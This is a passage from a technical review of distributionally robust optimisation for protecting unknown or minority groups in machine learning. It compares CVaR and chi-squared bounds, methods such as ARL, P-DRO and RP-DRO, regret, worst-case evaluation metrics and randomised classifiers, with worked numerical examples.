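Under the 0-1 loss the bound depends only on the overall error rate $e$. These are the limits it places on the error rate of any group with a share of at least 10%:

| Overall error rate | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Chi-squared, radius 9 | Chi-squared, radius 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% | 28.5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 21.7% | 64.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 30.8% | 90.5% |
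| 5% | 50% | 70.4% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bound reaches 100% at an overall error rate of about 1.2% with the paper's radius and 10% with the tighter radius. At higher overall error rates, the developer learns nothing from the bound, since no group's error rate can exceed 100%.

The values in the CVaR column are just $e/\alpha$. A group can't contain more errors than the whole population does, so a group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the population has an error rate of at most $e/\alpha$. This is true of any classifier, however the developer trained it. Minimizing the average 0-1 loss therefore gives the same guarantee with the lowest bound, because it achieves the lowest $e$.

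Training on cross-entropy doesn't produce a better guarantee about error rates. When a model gives a wrong answer, it has assigned the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. A group's error rate is therefore at most its average cross-entropy divided by 0.69, and so at most the CVaR of the cross-entropy divided by 0.69. But this last bound is also at least as large as the CVaR of the error, which is the smaller of $e/\alpha$ and 100%. Even if training on cross-entropy leads to a classifier that treats a minority better, the CVaR of the cross-entropy can't be used to guarantee the improvement.

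Hashimoto and colleagues respond to the result by Hu and colleagues. They accept that the bound can be loose for the 0-1 loss, but reply that it is still valid and in some cases nearly tight. The bound is valid, but it gives little help to a developer choosing between two classifiers, since it ranks them by average error. The point about tightness is stronger, though it depends on losses that aren't all zeros and ones.

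Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, attribute the looseness to the other populations in the ball. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the training data and might make up anything from 10% to 90% of future users. A Kullback-Leibler ball needs a radius of 1.15 to cover that range, and a ball of that size also contains populations in which the people within each group have changed in arbitrary ways. A classifier with a 10% error rate in both groups has a 10% error rate at every mix of the two, yet its worst-case error rate over the ball is about 74%. Their method avoids this problem by considering only changes in the groups' shares, but it requires group labels in the training data, which Hashimoto and colleagues don't have.

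### Where the bound is tight

The bound works best when members of the same group have similar losses. In the median-estimation example of Hashimoto and colleagues, each person corresponds to a number, the model outputs a single number $\theta$ for everybody, and a person's loss is the distance between the two. In a simplified version, 90% of people are at $-1$ and 10% are at $1$. For $\theta$ between these points, the average loss is

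$$0.9(1+\theta) + 0.1(1-\theta) = 1 + 0.8\,\theta.$$

ERM therefore chooses $\theta = -1$, which gives the majority a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2.

CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the average loss of the worst-off 10%. For negative $\theta$ those are the minority, with a loss of $1-\theta$, and for positive $\theta$ they are members of the majority, with a loss of $1+\theta$. CVaR is therefore $1 + |\theta|$, which equals the worst-group loss and is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where everyone has a loss of 1. The chi-squared objective gives the same values at either radius. Minimizing either objective protects the minority, but the average loss is 1, compared with 0.2 when the average itself is minimized. In the original example, people are spread out around the two points, and the DRO solution is close to $\theta = 0$.

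The optimisation is practical because the chi-squared score has an equivalent form with no adversary in it (Proposition 3 in the paper, taken from Duchi and Namkoong):

$$R_{\text{dro}}(\theta; \delta) = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ \sqrt{1+\delta}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\, \ell(\theta; z) - \eta)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2} + \eta \right\}.$$

Examples with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ drop out, and those above it count by the square of the excess. A developer can fix $\eta$, train with ordinary gradient methods, and repeat with other thresholds. (The paper prints $2\delta$ where this formula has $\delta$, because of Duchi and Namkoong's different convention for the chi-squared divergence. The result is a looser bound, but still a valid one.)

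Duchi and Namkoong show that worst-case training can find the best compromise between hidden groups even when people within a group differ. In their example, each group's data are scattered around its own centre with the same Gaussian noise, and the loss is the squared distance from a single estimate. Minimising CVaR at $\alpha = 1$ gives the overall mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the estimate approaches the point that minimises the worst-group loss, which a developer could otherwise find only by knowing the groups. If 90% of people are in a group centred on 0 and 10% are in a group centred on 10, the estimate moves from 1 to 5. They also prove a similar result for linear regression, where each hidden group follows its own linear relationship.

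A very small $\alpha$ helps here, unlike under the 0-1 loss, because the very largest losses come increasingly from the group whose centre is furthest away. This relies on the Gaussian noise and on infinite data.

However, continuous losses don't always lead to a different model from ERM. Duchi and Namkoong also consider the case where one linear model is correct for everyone and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Any other model's loss is then at least as likely to exceed any given level, so the correct model minimizes every f-divergence objective as well as the ERM objective. This agreement with ERM is harmless because no group would gain from a different model.

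A more serious failure occurs when a well-served group contains some people with very high losses. Suppose the population consists of:

- 80% who belong to the majority and have a loss of 0.1
- 10% who belong to the majority and have a loss of 3
- 10% who belong to the minority and have a loss of 1

The majority's average loss is 0.42, so the minority is the worst-off group. But CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 3, and the losses it averages all belong to majority members. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that in such a case DRO works to reduce the losses of the group with the lower average.

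Wrong labels can create the same pattern. If 10% of the labels in the data are wrong, a classifier that is right about every person has a measured error rate of 10%, and the bound for a 10% group is 100%. With the paper's radius, the bound reaches 100% when only 1.2% of the labels are wrong. An attacker could also plant high-loss examples that look like a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

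### When badly served users leave

The guarantee above concerns a fixed population, but badly served users may leave between one round of training and the next. Hashimoto and colleagues model the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$ as

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\, \nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their group's loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The future population now depends on the classifier, so a developer can't forecast it first and choose a classifier afterwards.

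If the loss is the 0-1 loss and $\nu(x) = 1 - x$, each group loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate each round. If the classifier doesn't change, group $k$'s size settles at $b_k/R_k$. The voice-command recogniser described earlier had error rates of 5% for accent A and 30% for accent B. If equal numbers of A and B speakers join each round, B speakers end up as 14% of users.

Retraining makes the imbalance between groups worse. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 70% of the population has the value 1 and the other 30% has the value 0. The model minimises the average squared loss, so it predicts the mean, which is closer to the majority's value. In each round, the majority's share rises by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses. Retraining on the current mix every round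 shrinks the minority from 30% to under 1% in five rounds.

Groups of equal size aren't safe either. Proposition 1 of Hashimoto and colleagues gives a condition under which a population that would otherwise reproduce itself is unstable, meaning that small deviations grow. For $K$ groups with equal sizes and equal losses $R$, the condition becomes

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1} \nabla L^{\top}\big) > \frac{K\,(1 - \nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

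Here $\nabla L$ contains the gradient of each group's loss, $H$ is the second derivative of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. The left side measures how strongly a small change in the groups' shares affects their losses. The right side is smaller when users react more sharply to a change in loss.

For two groups at $-1$ and $1$, with the squared loss and $\nu(x) = \exp(-x)$, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so equal group sizes are unstable. A small difference in size grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the larger group has a loss near 0 and keeps almost all its users. The smaller group has a loss near 4 and consists mostly of newcomers, and its share of the population tends to zero. With the absolute loss, the ERM solution jumps to the larger group as soon as the sizes differ, and no retention function can prevent this.

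Worst-case training would stabilise the same example, because minimising CVaR keeps the estimate at 0 as long as the smaller group's share is at least $\alpha$. Both groups then retain the same fraction of their users, and any difference in size shrinks to 37% of its previous value each round.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that the vicious circle is not limited to such small examples. They study two groups whose members stay or leave according to the same loss that training averages. If the groups are growing and start in the same proportions as their newcomers, once a group's share begins to fall, it keeps falling, provided that each change in the shares also changes the groups' losses.

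Proposition 4 of Hashimoto and colleagues states when a group's share will stay above $\alpha$ in the next round. Write $s_k$ for the group's share of newcomers and $\nu_{\max}$ for a ceiling on the fraction of users that any group retains. The condition is

$$R_k(\theta^{(t)}) \le \nu^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{(1-\nu_{\max})\, s_k}{\alpha}\right).$$

Suppose a group supplies 20% of newcomers, $\alpha$ is 10%, and no group retains more than 90% of its users. The group must then retain at least 80%, and if $\nu(x) = 1-x$ its loss may not exceed 0.2. Since $R_{\text{dro}}$ is an upper limit on every group's loss, a developer who gets $R_{\text{dro}}$ below the threshold in each round knows that the group will stay above the minimum size. The result rests on several assumptions:

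- All groups have the same retention function, and users react only to their group's average loss in the latest round.
- The number of newcomers is constant, even if the model serves their group badly, and each group's share of newcomers is above $\alpha$.
- Every group starts with a share above $\alpha$, and the total number of users is at most $\sum_k b_k/(1-\nu_{\max})$.
- The groups change in size, but the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

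The first, second and fourth of these are predictions about behaviour. Proposition 2 needs no forecast, but extending its protection over time does.

For error rates, the worst-case score can't confirm that the condition holds. Suppose that in the example above the minority has an error rate of 18% and the majority 12%. The minority is under its limit of 20%, so its share will stay above 10%. But the overall error rate is above 10%, so $R_{\text{dro}}$ is 100%. The same problem arises whenever $\nu(x) = 1-x$. The threshold is then $(1-\nu_{\max})s_k/\alpha$, which is below $e/\alpha$ because $1-\nu_{\max}$ can't exceed the overall error rate and $s_k$ is less than 1. The score is at least $e/\alpha$ or 100%, whichever is smaller, so it can meet the threshold only if the threshold is 100% or more. In that case newcomers alone would keep the group large enough, however badly the model served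 it. With continuous losses, the score can confirm the condition. For example, if everybody has a loss of 0.15, then $R_{\text{dro}}$ is 0.15 too. Hashimoto and colleagues say the condition is hard to verify in practice, and rely on simulations and a study of text autocompletion for evidence that DRO helps.

Jin and colleagues object that repeated DRO is not guaranteed to converge. That fairly describes Proposition 4, which keeps group shares above a minimum but allows them to fluctuate. Their counterexample is less convincing, because the model in it alternates forever between 0.2 and $-0.2$, and neither value solves the worst-case problem. The exact solution is 0, and the model would stay there.

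The most restrictive assumption is that people leave because of high loss. Zhang and colleagues show that if users leave because of errors, equalising the groups' losses preserves each group's share of users, while equalising another quantity generally doesn't. In speech recognition, errors are a plausible reason to leave. Applicants for loans or jobs may care more about being accepted, and a perfectly accurate model can still reject most of a group.

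Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. DRO protects whichever minorities have high losses, and these may not be the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination in the past.

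## Assumptions about who will be tested, and the metrics that follow from them

The proofs that favour average error assume an adversary that can weight each example separately. If the adversary must treat some examples alike, the worst case can depend on who bears the errors as well as on how many there are. Researchers have restricted the adversary in four main ways, by limiting it to categories the developer names, to groups a simple function can identify, to distributions a neural network can represent, or to changes in the inputs alone. Each restriction rests on a different assumption, and several of these can fail in a way that makes the original result hold again.

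### Categories that the developer names

Hu and colleagues ask the developer to sort the training examples into categories. The adversary may make a category more or less common but can't change what is in it. With $z$ for the category, $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the adversary's,

$$q(x, y \mid z) = p(x, y \mid z), \qquad q(z) \neq p(z).$$

The resulting score, the structural adversarial risk, is

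$$R_{\text{s-adv}}(\theta) = \max_{w \ge 0} \sum_z p(z)\, w(z)\, R_z(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z p(z)\, w(z) = 1, \;\; \sum_z p(z) f(w(z)) \le \delta,$$

where $R_z$ is the average loss in category $z$. Since right and wrong answers in a category share a weight, the score depends on each category's error rate and not just on the overall rate.

For the chi-squared divergence, and a $\delta$ that is not too large, the score splits into two parts:

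$$R_{\text{s-adv}}(\theta) = R(\theta) + \sqrt{\delta}\, \sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(\theta) - R(\theta)\big)^2}.$$

The first part is the average error, and the second is proportional to the spread of error rates across categories. Take classifiers A and B from the earlier example, with the minority and the majority as the categories. A's error rates of 64% and 4% have a spread of 18 percentage points, so at $\delta = 0.5$ its score is 10% plus 0.71 times 18, or about 23%. B has the same error rate in both groups, so its score is its average error of 12%, which is better than A's. The adversary's weights against A are 3.12 and 0.76, the same as without the restriction, but they now apply to the minority and the majority instead of to wrong and right answers.

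Hu and colleagues propose this score as a metric for evaluating classifiers, and describe $\delta$ as a setting that trades average error against sensitivity to a shift. If the score is read as a measure of fairness, $\delta$ sets how heavily inequality between groups counts against a classifier. In the example, B beats A at any $\delta$ above about 0.012, a very low value that lets the adversary raise the minority's share from 10% to just over 13%. If the minority made up 1% of the population and the group error rates stayed the same, $\delta$ would have to exceed 1.5 for B to win.

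The categories matter even more. If the developer sorts recordings by type of microphone, and the microphone has nothing to do with accent or errors, A's error rate is 10% in every category and B's is 12%, so A has the lower worst-case error at any $\delta$. At the other extreme, if every recording is its own category, the adversary is unrestricted again. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping data by class label, by sub-category (such as types A, B and C of flu), or by the time and place of collection, reasoning that examples collected in the same situation are likely to change in frequency together. That is a sensible way to prepare for a shift, but the categories need not be groups of people (some in their experiments were handwritten digits), and the method doesn't tell a developer whose complaint of unfairness to take seriously.

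The fast training formula for the chi-squared divergence also omits the requirement that weights be non-negative. This is usually harmless when $\delta$ is small. But with A's error rates and a $\delta$ above 9, the majority's weight would be negative, and training would reward mistakes on the majority.

### Groups that a simple function can find

A developer may have no group labels to sort by. In the United States, for instance, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or religion. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, rely on the traces that group membership leaves in the rest of the data, such as a link between race and postcode. Their method, ARL, trains two models in alternation. The learner tries to lower a weighted loss, and the adversary tries to raise it by choosing weights from each example's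 features $x$ and correct label $y$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell(\theta; z_i), \qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}.$$

The function $f_\phi$ gives each example a number between 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by $n$ shows what the learner minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell(\theta; z_i) \; + \; \frac{\sum_i f_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, \ell(\theta; z_i)}{\sum_i f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}.$$

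This is the average loss plus the average loss in whatever region of the data the adversary selects. The region has no minimum size, so the simplicity of $f_\phi$ has to limit which regions the adversary can select. ARL therefore assumes that protected groups are computationally identifiable, meaning that for each group, some function available to the adversary equals 1 for the group's members and 0 for everyone else.

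If the adversary can pick out the minority but no smaller group, B scores better on the objective, where lower is better. With the 0-1 loss, A scores 10% plus 64%, or 74%, and B scores 12% plus 12%, or 24%. If the adversary can pick out the errors themselves, the second term is 100% for both, so average error again decides the ranking and A scores better, with 110% against 112%.

Simplicity is weaker protection than it sounds, because the adversary sees the labels. Suppose the learner is a linear classifier that answers "yes" when a score $s(x)$ is above zero. Consider the adversary

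$$f(x, y) = \text{sigmoid}\big(k\,(a\,y - s(x) - a)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 or 0 and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $a$ is larger than any score and $k$ is very large, this function is close to 1 exactly when the right answer is "yes" and the learner says "no". It is linear in the features and the label, yet it isolates every missed "yes". By the definition above, people whom the classifier wrongly rejects are a computationally identifiable group.

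In practice, training on cross-entropy with a limited number of steps keeps the adversary from going this far. Lahoti and colleagues warn that a more expressive adversary may overfit to outliers, and report that a linear one worked best on their small datasets. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the adversary gave high weights to everyone with a high income, including people the learner classified correctly. It was upweighting the rarer label, which is not a demographic group, though it may overlap with one.

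They also tested the assumption by training a linear model to predict race and sex from the features and labels. Its accuracy for race was 90% on Adult, 94% on the law school dataset LSAC and 61% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. For sex it was 84%, 58% and 78%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the size of each group. If 90% of the people in a dataset belong to one race, a model that predicts that race for everyone is 90% accurate but can't tell the groups apart.

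The metric in Lahoti and colleagues' evaluation is the lowest AUC of any protected group. They chose AUC, which the proofs about error rates don't cover, because it doesn't depend on a decision threshold and isn't inflated when one label is rare. But a group's AUC compares its members only with each other. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5, and the scores are as follows:

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
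|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Minority | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The AUC is 100% in both groups, but the lender rejects every minority applicant who would have repaid. A developer who reports only the lowest group AUC would miss these rejections.

### Adversaries built from neural networks

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make the adversary a generative model, such as a language model that assigns a probability to every labelled sentence. Their method, P-DRO, solves

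$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\psi:\, \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi \| p) \le \kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q_\psi}[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

where $\psi$ denotes the generative model's parameters and $\kappa$ limits its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data. The hope is that such a model will shift towards kinds of sentence, such as those in a particular dialect, because it can't easily raise the probability of one odd example and leave similar ones alone.

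Enforcing the limit exactly is too hard, so Michel and colleagues replace it with a penalty during training, then discard any adversary whose estimated divergence exceeds $\log 10$. They chose this threshold by experiment, but it also corresponds to a minimum group size. A group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population has weights of at most $1/\alpha$, so its divergence is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. The threshold therefore admits every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, provided that the generative model can represent it.

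The successor method, RP-DRO, drops the generative model. In Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, a second network outputs a number $f_\psi(x, y)$ for each example, and the weights are proportional to its exponential:

$$\min_\theta \max_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_p[r_\psi(x,y)\, \ell(\theta; x, y)] - \tau\, \mathbb{E}_p[r_\psi \log r_\psi], \qquad r_\psi(x, y) \propto \exp(f_\psi(x, y)), \quad \mathbb{E}_p[r_\psi] = 1.$$

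A larger $\tau$ keeps the weights closer to 1. To avoid processing the whole dataset at each step, the method normalizes the weights within each small batch. As a side effect, an example's weight depends on the other examples in its batch, and with a batch size of one, the method becomes ERM.

For both methods, the evaluation metric is robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group in the test data. Choosing which version of a model to keep is harder because the developer has no group labels. P-DRO saves the adversaries from training and selects the model with the lowest loss against the worst of them. RP-DRO does the same with the 0-1 loss. This score does not collapse to average error, because the saved adversaries are a short, fixed list and their weights are not fitted to the errors of the model being compared. Two models with equal error rates can therefore still get different scores.

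But a big enough network can approximate an unrestricted adversary. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that the real restriction comes from training the two networks together, each taking one step at a time, so that the adversary never fully adapts to the classifier's current mistakes. They tested this on an artificial problem with two groups, one of them rare. When the adversary took extra steps between the classifier's updates, accuracy on the worse-served group fell, and it fell further with larger adversaries.

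If that explanation is right, the groups that RP-DRO protects depend partly on how fast the adversary learns. A developer can't list these groups or even state a rule for membership, so they would find it hard to tell a user whether the method covers people like that user. This dependence may also make the method more tolerant of wrong labels, since isolated errors are harder to learn than systematic ones.

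### A prediction, or a choice of groups

Zhai and colleagues describe these three replies as making extra assumptions about the testing distribution. The description fits Hu and colleagues' account best, because they say the categories should come from the user's knowledge of how the population might shift, which is a forecast.

The main evaluation of ARL draws its training and test data from the same datasets, so it does not assume that the population will change. Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the data, trained the model, and then used race and sex to divide the test data into groups. (A separate experiment does create a mismatch, by changing the share of women in the training data only.) The evaluation assumes that groups defined by race and sex correlate with the features and labels, which anyone with the group labels can check in the existing data. That assumption rests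 on a decision that race and sex define the groups that matter.

P-DRO falls in between. Michel and colleagues require the uncertainty set to contain the test distributions of interest, but to be small enough that a model could do well on every distribution in it. Their evaluations use groups within an existing dataset, such as tweets sorted by dialect, although the requirement seems to call for a forecast of the test distributions.

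One could defend Zhai and colleagues by calling each group's data a test distribution. Their statement is then true of all three replies, but it means only that somebody must decide which groups to examine. None of the three objectives needs a prediction about the test population. Even if the population never changes, B scores better than A under the structural adversarial risk, and also under ARL if its adversary can find the minority but not the individual errors. These methods do need a view about which sets of people have a claim to protection, and for P-DRO and RP-DRO that view is implicit in the design of a network.

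### Changes in the inputs alone

ARL, P-DRO and RP-DRO all let the adversary see the labels, and that is how it can find the errors. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, take the labels away. Their adversary chooses which inputs $X$ become more common, and the loss at each input is an average over everyone who has that input:

$$\sup_{Q_X} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q_X}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; X, Y) \mid X\big]\Big],$$

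where $Q_X$ ranges over all distributions of inputs that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. This equals the CVaR of the averaged loss. Under the 0-1 loss, an average can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the proofs about losses with two values don't apply.

Averaging the loss at each input removes one of the worst problems with the unrestricted bound. When a tenth of the labels are wrong, even a classifier that is right about every person has an ordinary CVaR of 100% at $\alpha = 0.1$. If the wrong labels are equally likely at every input, the classifier's averaged loss is 10% everywhere, so the new score is also 10%.

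The restriction assumes that people with identical features have the same chance of each label, whatever their group. Duchi and colleagues consider this reasonable when human annotators assign the labels by looking at the features. It is much less reasonable when the label records something that happens to a person. In predicting reoffending, for example, people with the same features may differ in income or neighbourhood, which may be linked to race.

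When the assumption is false, a group can be badly served without the score showing it. In the earlier example of "pen" and "pin", answering "pen" gives an averaged loss of 20%, and all the errors fall on minority speakers. Their recordings sound identical to the majority's, so the adversary can't separate them. If these recordings are the whole population, the score is 20% at any $\alpha$, although the minority's error rate is 100%. For such cases, Duchi and colleagues offer a version in which the developer states how far the averaged loss could move if the hidden factor were known. Here it moves by 80 percentage points. As the stated amount grows, the method turns back into ordinary worst-case training.

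A different problem arises if each input has only one true label. There is then nothing to average. The loss at every input is 0 or 1, the score is $\min(1, e/\alpha)$ as before, and the classifier with the lowest average error wins. To help in this case the method needs a further restriction, that similar inputs get similar weights. In its simplest form,

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le L\, \|x - x'\|,$$

where $h$ is the adversary's weight before rescaling. At $L = 0$ all weights are equal and the method is ERM. As $L$ goes to infinity it becomes the unrestricted adversary again.

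Suppose the minority's recordings lie in a separate region, far from the majority's, and errors are spread evenly within each region. With a suitably small $L$, the adversary can favour the minority's region but can't single out the wrong answers within it. At $\alpha = 0.1$, A's score is then close to 64% and B's is 12%.

Smoothness can be read as a condition on groups. Duchi and colleagues prove that their smooth score is an upper limit on the loss of any sufficiently large group whose share of the population changes gradually with the features. Gradual change may be plausible for accents, which shade into one another, but it is less plausible for a group with a sharp boundary, such as the residents of one side of a street. Similarity also depends on how the developer measures distance between inputs, and a measure that is barely affected by accent will not separate the two groups in the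 example.

The statistical price is high too. The developer rarely has several labels for the same input, so the method has to borrow information from nearby inputs, and there are fewer of these as the number of features grows. Duchi and colleagues' general guarantee on the excess loss shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $p$ is a setting between 1 and 2. With ten features and $p = 2$, halving the guaranteed error takes about 2,000 times as much data. They report much better performance than this in their experiments.

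### When everyone shares the same label rule

The assumption that the label rule is the same in every group has an awkward consequence. A group's error rate is an average, over the inputs its members have, of the chance of a mistake at each input:

$$R_g(h) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_g}\big[\Pr(Y \ne h(X) \mid X)\big].$$

If $\Pr(Y \mid X)$ is the same for every group, the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is also the target of ERM, has the lowest possible chance of error at every input. It therefore minimises every group's error rate at once, however the groups differ in their inputs, and no worst-case objective can reduce any group's error rate further.

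So worst-case training over inputs can help only if the model can't represent the Bayes-optimal classifier, or if there are too few data to find it. Limits on the model can matter a great deal. Suppose a screening test gives a low, middle or high reading, and the population consists of:

- 50% who belong to the majority, have a low reading and are healthy
- 40% who belong to the majority, have a middle reading and are ill
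- 10% who belong to the minority, have a high reading and are healthy

A model with a single cut-off can classify everyone above a low reading as ill, which is right for the whole majority and wrong for the whole minority. It can also classify everyone as healthy, which is right for the whole minority and wrong for 44% of the majority. ERM produces the first model, and minimizing worst-group loss produces the second. A model with two cut-offs could classify everyone correctly, which would remove the conflict between the groups. When the groups share a label rule, a more flexible model or more data from the neglected group may improve fairness more than a different objective would.

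### Comparing each group with its own best

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier can have a higher error rate in one group than in another, because some inputs are harder to classify. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient groups, notes that these differences in the best achievable performance complicate any definition of the worst case.

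One response is to measure regret, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for it:

$$\max_{g} \Big( R_g(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_g(\theta') \Big).$$

Suppose the lowest achievable error rates are 30% for the minority and 5% for the majority. One classifier has error rates of 30% and 20%, and another has 32% and 6%. Minimizing worst-group loss selects the first, which lowers the minority's error rate by 2 percentage points but raises the majority's by 14. Regret is the gap between a group's error rate and its lowest achievable rate. The highest regret is 15 points for the first classifier and 2 for the second, so minimizing the highest regret selects the second. If all groups share a label rule and the model is flexible enough, the Bayes-optimal classifier brings every group's regret to zero.

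Regret is difficult to measure for the groups that most need attention, because the lowest achievable loss for each group has to be estimated from data about that group. The patient study found that even ordinary performance figures were imprecise for small groups with few cases. It is easier to compare a model's loss on each group with that of a fixed baseline model. Duchi and colleagues mention statistical methods that do this, though they require some knowledge of the groups.

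Using regret instead of loss does not by itself avoid the result of the proofs either. A large network can often fit every training example, in which case the lowest achievable training loss is zero for any reweighting of the data. Regret then equals loss, and training against an unrestricted adversary leads back to minimizing average error.

Regret is also open to a moral objection, because a group's lowest achievable error rate depends on the data the developer has collected. If minority speakers are recorded over poor telephone lines, that rate is high, and regret excludes it as if nobody were responsible, even though better equipment might remove most of the error.

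### Testing a model after training

A developer can also leave training alone and use a worst-case metric only to judge the result. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the developer choose a set of attributes $Z$, such as age, race or the length of a document. They average the loss over people with the same attributes and take the CVaR of those averages:

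$$W_\alpha = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu(Z)\big), \qquad \mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; X, Y) \mid Z].$$

The metric covers every combination of the chosen attributes, so the developer doesn't have to name the groups. Instead of choosing a group size, the developer can fix the highest acceptable loss and report $\alpha^*$, the smallest size at which all groups are within that limit. A low $\alpha^*$ means that even small groups get acceptable service.

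The result depends on $Z$. Here is $\alpha^*$ for classifiers A and B when the highest acceptable error rate is 20%:

| Attributes in $Z$ | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the minority | 37.5% | 0% |
| Something unrelated to the errors | 0% | 0% |
| All features and the correct label | 50% | 60% |

If the attribute is minority membership, B is acceptable for groups of any size and A is not. If the attribute is irrelevant, both are acceptable. If $Z$ contains all the features and the label, it determines whether the classifier is right, so $\alpha^*$ is just the average error divided by 20%, and A does better. Li, Namkoong and Xia describe this last choice as the most conservative, which is misleading for error rates because the metric then no longer depends on who bears the errors.

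They applied the metric to models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients, using squared error as the loss and all the patients' features as $Z$. A linear model did about as well as more complicated ones, even for the worst 5% of patients. But for all the models, the loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average. An average would have hidden this, and so would a comparison by age or race alone, because the errors varied most across combinations of the two.

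Their other study is about forecasting. Four models classified satellite images by land use with similar accuracy, 59% to 61%, on images from before 2014. The model with the lowest average loss did not have the lowest worst-case loss over attributes such as region and year. On images from 2016 to 2018, the model with the lowest worst-case loss had the highest accuracy both overall (56%, against 51% to 53% for the others) and on images from Africa (38%, against 31% to 33%). This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four models, and the most accurate model had been trained on a far larger collection of images than the others.

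The metric also needs a second model to predict the loss from $Z$, since nobody observes the average loss at each combination of attributes. Li, Namkoong and Xia correct the estimate by replacing the predicted losses in the apparent worst group with the observed losses. The correction can't add people whom the second model wrongly left out of that group, so it can still miss a small group with high losses.

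Some recent work focuses on the gap between groups rather than the loss of the worst group. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, note that measures such as equalised odds, which compares groups' rates of correct and mistaken approvals, can vary sharply from one sample of 1,000 people to the next. They therefore report the largest gap over a Wasserstein ball, a set of populations reachable by moving people's features a limited distance. Nobody may change group or label, so the shares of groups and labels stay fixed. Hu and colleagues, and later Taturyan and colleagues (2026), assume nearly the reverse, that the shares change while the people within each group stay the same.

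The ball can represent a future shift or ignorance about the present, because a developer who has only a sample doesn't know the exact population even if it never changes. Ehyaei and colleagues prove conditions under which the largest gap in the ball around the sample limits the gap in the real population with high probability. Using the ball this way requires reliable group labels but no forecast. However, a small gap can still mean bad service for everyone. A lender that rejects every applicant has a gap of zero anywhere in the ball. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that some non-constant classifier can meet any tolerance, but they don't show that it will be accurate.

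## Randomised classifiers as a way to avoid those assumptions

Zhai and colleagues leave the adversary unrestricted and instead use a classifier that keeps several trained models and predicts using one drawn at random with fixed probabilities. They argue that worst-case training can then differ from ERM without any extra assumption about the test population.

### How chance changes the score

If the classifier draws model $s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, the expected loss of person $i$ is

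$$L_i = \sum_s \lambda_s\, \ell_i^s,$$

where $\ell_i^s$ is 1 if model $s$ is wrong about that person and 0 if it is right. $L_i$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and not just 0 or 1 as with a deterministic classifier. Two classifiers with the same average error can therefore have different CVaRs, depending on how they spread the risk of error across people.

Proposition 2 compares a deterministic and a randomised classifier that have the same average error $e$. It says that the randomised one never has the higher CVaR. The proof takes one line, because the adversary can give nobody a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$:

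$$\sum_i w_i L_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_i L_i = \frac{e}{\alpha}.$$

A weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1 either, so the randomised classifier scores at most $\min(1, e/\alpha)$, which is the deterministic classifier's score.

Zhai and colleagues illustrate the gain from randomising with five models, each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong about the same person. Each model alone has a CVaR of 100% at $\alpha = 0.1$, because it is wrong about everyone in its worst-off tenth. Choosing one of the five at random, with equal probability, gives half the population a 20% chance of error and the other half none. The average error is still 10%, but CVaR falls to 20%.

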